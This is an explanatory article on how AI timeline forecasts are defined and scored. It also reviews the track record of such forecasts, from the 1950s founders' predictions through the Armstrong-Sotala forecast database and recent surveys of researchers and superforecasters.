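# The Track Record of AI Timeline Forecasts, and Why Breakthroughs Are So Often Said to Be a Decade Away

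## What an AI timeline forecast is and how it is scored

An AI timeline forecast states when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given ability, either as a date or as probabilities over dates. Researchers, company founders, journalists and professional forecasters have made them since the 1950s. Some forecasts concern a single skill, such as beating the world chess champion. The most disputed ones concern human-level AI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Most people in the field now call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they define it differently. Governments, investors and laboratories plan around these dates, so the quality of past forecasts matters. Judging a forecast requires knowing what the forecaster claimed and what would have counted as being right.

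### Four kinds of claim

Suppose four people make forecasts about driverless trucks. The first expects that by 2035 a truck will have driven an ordinary freight route with nobody in the cab. This is a forecast of an ability by a date, and a single demonstration would settle it. The second expects driverless trucks to carry half of all freight by 2035. This is a forecast of economic use by a date, and it depends on regulators, insurers and the price of new trucks as well as on software. The third gives a probability by a date, a 60% chance of the demonstration by 2035, which would not be refuted just because 2035 passed without one. The fourth gives a probability distribution over dates: 10% by 2028, 50% by 2034, 80% by 2050, and the remaining 20% for later or never.

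People who argue about AI often confuse what it can do with how widely it is used. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. In American factories, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so nobody knows how long the delay will be for AI.

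A forecast that gives only a year also leaves out how likely the forecaster thinks the event is by then. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) notes that one person "predicts" the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year when it seems almost certain. The person with the truck distribution could honestly answer 2034 in the first sense and some year after 2050 in the second.

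The usual summary of a distribution is the median forecast, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened (here, 2034). The median leaves out the spread, so someone who gives 10% by 2033 and 90% by 2036 may have the same median but very different expectations.

A group's median forecast is its middle answer, and in one survey the wording of the question alone moved it by two decades. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI, and others how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports from the raw answers that the first group's median was 20 years, while the second group's median probability was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

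The survey team got its published date, 2047, by fitting a curve to each person's replies, averaging the curves, and finding the year at which the average crossed 50%. Strictly, then, 2047 is neither of these middle answers. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the distribution rather than a median year alone.

### What "human-level AI by 2040" means

Suppose a forecaster predicts "human-level AI by 2040". In 2040, a company sells a system that does nearly all desk work, in every profession, better than nine in ten professionals. But it costs three times as much as a person would, and no robot can plumb a bathroom. Whether the forecast was right depends on the definition of "human-level AI".

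*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that costs more than human workers or cannot do plumbing does not meet this definition.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a looser test. Machines must do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and the tasks come from a standard database of occupations. The test has no price condition. It still counts physical work such as plumbing, so whether machines pass would depend on how many of the listed tasks are manual.

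The forecaster was right under the definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments).

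Small changes in wording can have large effects on forecasts, even among the same kind of respondents. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so this date should be close to the date for "every task". In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for even odds was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The occupations question is about what machines *could* do, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as a forecast of adoption. For the tasks question, AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

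Whether AGI already exists also depends on how it is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it checks the claim against several families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on a profile of mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a fairly loose definition, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

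A forecast needs a definition and someone to apply it. Resolution means deciding, by a rule fixed beforehand, whether the forecast event has happened. For *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, a system counts if someone demonstrates that it meets the listed criteria or if its developers credibly state that it does. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The Forecasting Research Institute instead counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its own panel agree that it exists, so panellists who answer that question are forecasting the panel's future opinion as well as the technology.

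This can change what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would pick that scenario as the closest match. The institute corrected the wording after readers criticised it, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

A forecast can't be scored unless it defines what it predicts. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that this prediction gives no definition, so nobody will know how to score it. Benaich does score his own predictions, though. He counted two of the previous year's ten as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses, and he judges a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the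 easiest.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The fair test of a forecaster is calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events she gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. If one of them doesn't, that doesn't by itself mean she made a mistake, because she expected about three in ten not to happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If fifty of a hundred events happen, a forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose another forecaster gave 80% to fifty of the events, of which forty happened, and 20% to the other fifty, of which ten happened. Those forecasts are just as well calibrated and far more informative.

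The Brier score rewards both virtues. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for weather forecasts; Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used a version that runs from 0 to 2. The form now common runs from 0 to 1. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the result:

(stated probability − outcome)²

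The score for many events is the mean of their individual scores, and lower is better. A forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while the more informative forecaster in the example above scores 0.16.

In an invented example, Ada gives an event a 5% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it happens. Ada's score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and Ben's is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If the event had not happened, Ada would have scored 0.0025 and Ben 0.09.

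Ben did better, but we can't conclude much about either forecaster from one event. He gave it six times the probability Ada did, which is some evidence in his favour. However, events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 5% still happen one time in twenty, and a reader who sees only that one forecast will underrate her. The event also doesn't show that 30% was a good estimate. If the true chance was 90%, both forecasts were far too low.

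Suppose Ada gives a 5% chance, and Ben a 30% chance, to each of a hundred unrelated events. If five of the events happen, Ada's average score is 0.0475 and Ben's is 0.11. If thirty happen, Ada's is 0.2725 and Ben's is 0.21. Ada wins if 17 or fewer events happen, and Ben wins if 18 or more do. If the true chance of each event is 5%, 18 or more almost never happen, and if it is 30%, 17 or fewer happen less than once in a hundred tries, so luck rarely decides the winner in either case. On average, the best score goes to the person who states the true chance, so forecasters have no reason to report a higher or lower chance than they believe.

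Forecasting questions about AI can be related. When AI progress speeds up, scores on dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which developers test AI systems) exceed expectations together, so a forecaster who misses fifty such questions in one year may have made only one mistake.

Forecasters must also be scored on the same events. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns against comparing Brier scores from different samples because some events are easier to forecast than others. For example, a forecaster in a desert can score well by always predicting no rain.

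### Scoring a forecast for 2050 today

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, in spring 2026, gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, by the panel's own definition and vote. On the condition that it does, the experts gave 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A reader could easily take 2050 for the year of even odds. Multiplying through by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds fall somewhere after 2050. (This is rough, since it multiplies one panel median by another.)

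No one can resolve that forecast yet, but we can already score the probability it implies for any year that has passed. Someone who in 2016 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 must also have had some probability in mind for 2025, say 10%. If it had not arrived by the end of 2025, that 10% scores 0.01, while a rival's 60% scores 0.36. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues will soon provide a real example. Its combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, which will score 0.01 if 2027 ends without it and 0.81 if it arrives in time.

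Until the event happens, this kind of scoring can only penalize people who expected AI too soon. It does not distinguish a sound forecast of 2050 from a foolish forecast of 2150, because both put low probabilities on the early years and so both score well.

Forecasts of intermediate steps help with that. The same panel forecast the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, within three weeks, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was nearly all the progress the experts had expected by December.

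How useful such a result is for judging a forecast about 2050 depends on whether the forecaster's argument relies on that step. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what high scores lead to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025, and the slight lead of those who expected it later could have been due to chance. Sarma and colleagues add that no AGI forecast has resolved, and that good calibration on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

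### Late, early and wrong

Suppose a forecaster is certain that something will happen in 2030, and it happens in 2033. On the question "by the end of 2030?" she gets the worst possible score, 1, the same as if it had never happened. That seems harsh, but it can be softened by asking the same question for every year and adding up the scores. She then gets 1 for each of 2030, 2031 and 2032, a total of 3. If the event happens in 2060 instead, the total is 30. If it happens in 2027, three years earlier than she predicted, the total is again 3. Statisticians use a continuous version of this sum, the continuous ranked probability score, which works for whole distributions as well as single dates.

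A late forecast is right about the event but wrong about the date. A forecast is more seriously wrong if the event never happens, or if the reasons given for expecting it turn out to be false. Nobody can tell these errors apart before the event happens. Every forecaster whose date has passed would prefer to call the forecast late, but that defense earns credit only after the event happens.

The old complaint that AI is always twenty years away is about forecasts that named too early a date, but recent forecasts have tended to be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem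 on the equations of fluid flow. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to err towards optimism, and the advances they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

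## The first AI researchers' forecasts, 1956 to 1973

The complaint that AI is always twenty years away goes back to forecasts by a few of the field's founders. Nearly all their dates were too early, several by decades. But some of their best-known forecasts were narrower than the usual quotations suggest, and the man said to have made the most extreme one denied making it.

### The Dartmouth proposal

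Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) had asked for ten people and two months in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in one summer, but set no date for human-level AI.

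The plan was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The organisers conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to imitate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that this forecast would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. The organisers had long experience of turning hard problems into simple models that worked, and computers were already doing calculations that had once required very skilled people. But the IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had only about nine kilobytes of memory. Anyone who thought such a machine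 needed only better programs was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted, and in 1955 nobody could show whether that was true. Fifty years later John McCarthy, the first-named organiser, said the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought", according to Muehlhauser's (2016) history of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

### Simon's ten-year forecasts

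The first well-known dated forecasts came from Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, and his collaborator Allen Newell. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) printed an address that Simon had given in Pittsburgh in November 1957. Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". He also forecast that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

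Simon told his audience that successful examples were "still very few". One program could learn to distinguish the letters O and A. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Other machines played fair checkers or rudimentary chess.

The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that this took vastly more powerful computers than Simon had. The theorem forecast is harder to date because Simon did not say how important the theorem had to be. He also set no test for the music forecast. A "competent judge" had already told him that music composed by a computer at the University of Illinois was aesthetically interesting, so by a lenient standard that forecast might have come true almost as soon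 as he made it.

Simon never disowned his four forecasts. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange about where the chess forecast had appeared, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. At least the chess forecast had failed by the deadline he set.

Simon also made a much larger claim in the address, that machines would come to handle every kind of problem the human mind had tackled. He expected this "in a visible future" but gave no date.

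In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote that line as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, and usually leave out the sentences around it. Simon was applying the doctrine of comparative advantage, under which a workforce is most productive when each worker does the tasks at which he is relatively best, even if somebody else is better at all of them. He expected people to keep their greatest relative advantage in jobs on rough ground, such as driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and in services that depend on meeting face to face.

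Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have meant human-level AI at all. That may be too generous, because people would keep a comparative advantage in something even if machines could do everything. The passage is therefore compatible with the bold claim about what machines could do, which had not come true by 1980. The passage does show that Simon did not expect human work to disappear. He forecast how machines would be used much better than what they would be able to do. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) judges that the essay's account of how people and machines would divide the work held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's forecasts about AI research.

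### Good's receding date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking, published four forecasts in eleven years, so changes in his predictions are the easiest to trace. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. He assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He weighed the enormous number of neurons in the human cortex against the speed of electronic parts, which he thought might work a million times as fast as neurons within ten years.

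Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a single year, 1978, and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that the hard part was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to get that far and only about a million more to produce humans, so the steps from lizard to baby and from baby to Newton should be comparatively easy. He added that he might be wrong, and that machines might turn out to be only "fantastically useful" for retrieving information.

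Good (1964) then set a higher target in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser reports that the date had become "c. 1994 ± 10" in Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*.

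| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that take on the hardest problems in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1964 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 36 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | 24 |

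Between 1962 and 1970, Good's expected date moved sixteen years later. The change of target explains little of this, because he expected the useful mechanical brain and the ultraintelligent machine to arrive only a short time apart. He believed that a mechanical brain would hardly be useful until it was almost good enough to design its successors, and that an "explosion" of ever better machines would then follow quickly. Both of his ranges have now run out, so they were too narrow as well as too early. He was more perceptive about the method. In 1964 he expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, trained by reward and punishment and fluent in ordinary language.

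### Minsky, McCarthy and the *Life* article

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, but the word "may" means the forecast can hardly be scored. In 1967 he was firmer, convinced that researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that period ended in the 1990s with the problem unsolved.

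The most extreme forecast of the period is attributed to Minsky, who may never have made it. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and that it would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Darrach added that colleagues found this a little wishful and commonly said they would need fifteen years.

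Minsky denied the quotation after it was printed, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called it "made up". Muehlhauser, who gathered these denials from histories of the field, also found clear errors in the article, which was about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described things he had never seen and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky's 1967 forecast was bold enough that he could have said something similar to a reporter, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. But the quotation is still poor evidence of what Minsky believed,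 because he disputed it and the article was so careless.

Minsky remembered his own view at the time as closer to McCarthy's, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest version of McCarthy's estimate that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977, when McCarthy said "five to 500 years". That range, from 1982 to 2477, can hardly be wrong, but it is almost useless for planning. McCarthy gave a wide range because he thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Armstrong and colleagues similarly distinguish grind, which a good manager can schedule, from insight, which nobody can. If human-level AI needed insight, McCarthy was right to give a very wide range.

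McCarthy may have learned this caution late. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

### What other researchers expected

Some of their contemporaries were more cautious than Simon, Good and Minsky. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had also signed the Dartmouth proposal. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that search by rules of thumb, but he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was openly unimpressed. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told him that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked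 how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

The only survey from the period suggests that doubters were common. In 1972 researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years (the figures are rounded). So nearly three quarters rejected the kind of date that Simon had made famous.

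Even so, the median answer was between 1992 and 2022, which was too early under all but the loosest definitions of human-level AI. The survey did not record how confident people were. It also came after several years of disappointing results, and the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960. Armstrong and colleagues treat it as one piece of evidence that experts who publish forecasts differ from the rest of their field.

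### Why the optimists were wrong

Chess misled many early AI researchers. Good players seemed exceptionally intelligent, so researchers presumed that a program that played great chess would contain whatever made people intelligent, and that they could then apply the same principles elsewhere. In a 1983 account quoted by Muehlhauser, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the historian of AI Pamela McCorduck remark that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and how many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Deep Blue, which eventually beat the world champion, could only play chess.

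Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. The early researchers naturally assumed that the same tasks would be hard for both. Computers did difficult arithmetic in the 1950s, but for decades they could not recognise a face or follow a conversation. People do these things without knowing how, so the researchers had no idea how much there was to program.

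The researchers also treated success on a simplified problem as the first step towards solving the full one. A program that weighs ten options at each step has 1,000 sequences to check in a three-step problem and ten billion in a ten-step problem, so a method that works well on a small example may be useless on a slightly bigger one. The Dartmouth organisers knew that trying every possibility was inefficient, but the shortcuts that researchers found tended to work only in the small worlds they had built. SHRDLU, a program from 1971, could respond sensibly to a request to pick up a big red block but, as Armstrong and colleagues note, could not understand those words in a more general setting. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively in 1974, but that when he came back a few years later, the simple demonstrations had turned out to be no more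 than simple demonstrations.

### Dreyfus's criticism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, foresaw much of this in his 1965 RAND report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he expanded into the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He identified a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way. He thought decent chess programs were still a long way off. His reasons for doubt were that human language is ambiguous and depends on context, that people recognise objects by unconscious processes, and that programs of the day worked quite differently.

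Armstrong and colleagues judge Dreyfus right about most of this, and for the right reasons, but think he pushed the argument to extremes. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to look to "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, produce intelligible translations and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which depends on wordplay. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more kindly, because when Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer could not do something, he often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. This excuses some of his predictions, but not his advice to look beyond digital machines, since the systems that overcame the problems he described run on digital hardware.

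When Armstrong and colleagues posted their analysis online as *AI prediction case study 2*, one commenter compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock. Someone who always answers "never" will be right for as long as progress is slow, but others can learn nothing from the method. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus's report gave correct and specific explanations at a time when most experts disagreed. The objection has force against Dreyfus's general record as a forecaster, but he also explained why other forecasters were wrong.

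Armstrong and colleagues think the evidence available in 1965 favoured the experts, who had built working systems, over Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no technical background and an insulting tone. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared Simon and Minsky's optimism after talking to them for fifteen hours, but that forty hours of serious study would probably have brought him closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't set aside what he knows about the next fifty years.

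### Lost funding, and fewer forecasts

Governments gradually lost patience with AI research. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. The US defence research agency, DARPA, cut its AI spending at about the same time. Many histories call this period the first "AI winter". However, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson recalled that hopes for practical applications kept overall funding up, and he counted the decade from about 1975 as boom years.

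Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. He found that few experts after that discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how badly the early forecasts had done. The collection of published forecasts he examined has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated the growth of computing power. AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the excitement was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, such as configuring orders for computers.

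For about two of the past seven decades, most AI researchers made no such promises, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field has constantly overpromised. The evidence is limited because Muehlhauser's search was not systematic and researchers who publish no dates may still have hopes. But some researchers tried to restrain the enthusiasm. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, near the height of the expert-systems boom, at which senior researchers warned their colleagues that expectations were too high and might end in disaster.

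## Two studies of old predictions: the 2012 database and Kurzweil's forecasts

Forecasts often become famous because they were extreme, so a few quotations from Simon, Good and Minsky can't show what people usually predicted. Two studies tried to be more systematic. In one, researchers collected all the AI predictions they could find and looked for patterns in the dates. In the other, volunteers checked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions one by one.

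### From 257 statements to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and gathered 257 predictions about AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the collection, defining "prediction" broadly to include conditional scenarios, plans, and philosophical arguments that AI is impossible. Only 95 of the 257 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI.

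To make the predictions comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called its "median" estimate. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, Armstrong used that year. He used the midpoint of a range and the middle expert's answer in a survey. He did not adjust the dates of forecasters who had described something slightly below human-level AI or far above it, because the list had about as many of one as of the other.

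He had to guess what vague forecasts meant. "Within forty years" might mean that AI will take about forty years, or that it could come at any time before then, and the midpoint rule turns the second meaning into a forecast of twenty years. AI Impacts later pointed out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. So the rule itself may have put some forecasts at around twenty years.

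### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 forecasts as expert, and 21 of them (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the other 33 forecasts (39%). No other ten-year range was as common. This is the main statistical support for the complaint that AI is always about twenty years away, though nearly two thirds of the forecasts fell outside the range.

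The forecasts also varied widely. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and seven of the 95 dates were after 2100. When Armstrong and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2014, they left out those seven and found a standard deviation of 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. They concluded, as the 2012 paper had, that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive.

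Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. They had predicted about as long a wait as the other forecasts, and Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasts suffered from the same biases. But fifteen is a small number, and a similar wait doesn't show that the newer forecasts will fail too. "Twenty years" meant 1980 in a forecast from 1960 and 2030 in one from 2010. If people keep predicting human-level AI in twenty years and it does arrive, some of them will have been right.

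Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation for early dates, the Maes-Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the law in 2007, and it is named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law as applied to AI, forecasters expect the technology to arrive near the end of their own lives, perhaps just in time to save them from death.

For 55 of the forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the estimated death. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about one in six would fall in that range. The data therefore gave the law little support.

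### A misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that this label had been mistaken for expert status, and he and Armstrong both accepted that the finding was based on an error.

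The label seems to have covered experts who gave a date from intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter did. Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. Good, Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and two others had each made several predictions and appeared in both groups, so the study was partly comparing people with themselves.

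AI Impacts estimated that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. The labels were still related to expertise, but too weakly to show whether experts and non-experts differ. The 2014 paper repeated the claim before anyone had found the error, so it gives no independent support.

Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally compared forecasts based on unexplained expert opinion with all the others, and found them similar. AI Impacts doubted that this was good evidence that arguments and models make little difference to the dates people choose, because the same person often gives reasons on one occasion and not on another. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly depends on whether he mentions computer hardware.

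### What survives the correction

The error did not affect the pooled dates or the test of the Maes-Garreau law, but the list had other problems. AI Impacts' cleaned-up version, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, leaves out survey results, duplicates, statements that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also drops some entries that had been collected in a biased way and adds a few that the original search had missed, for a total of 65 predictions.

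AI Impacts grouped the forecasters by their work rather than by whether they were experts, separating people who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. Armstrong then calculated how many in each group had predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, and how many in more than 75 years. The last column of the table comes from AI Impacts and covers only predictions made since 2000. It gives the median year from which forecasters thought AI would be more likely than not.

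| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong saw a clear preference for predicting AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but he warned that the data were extremely sparse. His percentages are consistent with groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 54% for AGI researchers probably represents seven people.

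The pattern remains, but it is weaker than it first looked. In the original list, 36% of forecasts fell within a ten-year range, while in the regrouped list the same share fell within a 15-year range. The median wait in the cleaned list was about 30 years, not 20. Among AI researchers who did not work on AGI, nearly as many chose a date more than 75 years away as chose one 10 to 25 years away.

AGI researchers were more optimistic than their colleagues, by 18 years at the median. People who expect a technology soon are more likely to work on it, and people who work on it may also come to expect it sooner. The data can't separate these effects. They also don't show that the AGI researchers were wrong, since their median date of 2033 is still seven years away.

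People who volunteer a date in public also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared the public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar groups. About half of the surveys gave noticeably later dates and the rest gave about the same ones, and AI Impacts put the overall difference at around a decade. At a 2009 conference on AGI, for instance, the median survey answer was 2040, compared with 2033 in similar public statements. One likely reason is that people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. The matching was rough, but one flaw in it probably hides part of the gap, because someone who says in public that AI will exist by 2060 may expect it much sooner, whereas surveys usually ask for the year by which AI is as likely as not to exist. Judging the field by its members' public statements therefore tends to make it seem more optimistic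 than it is.

The cleaned list also counts against the Maes-Garreau law. If people expected AI just before their own deaths, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

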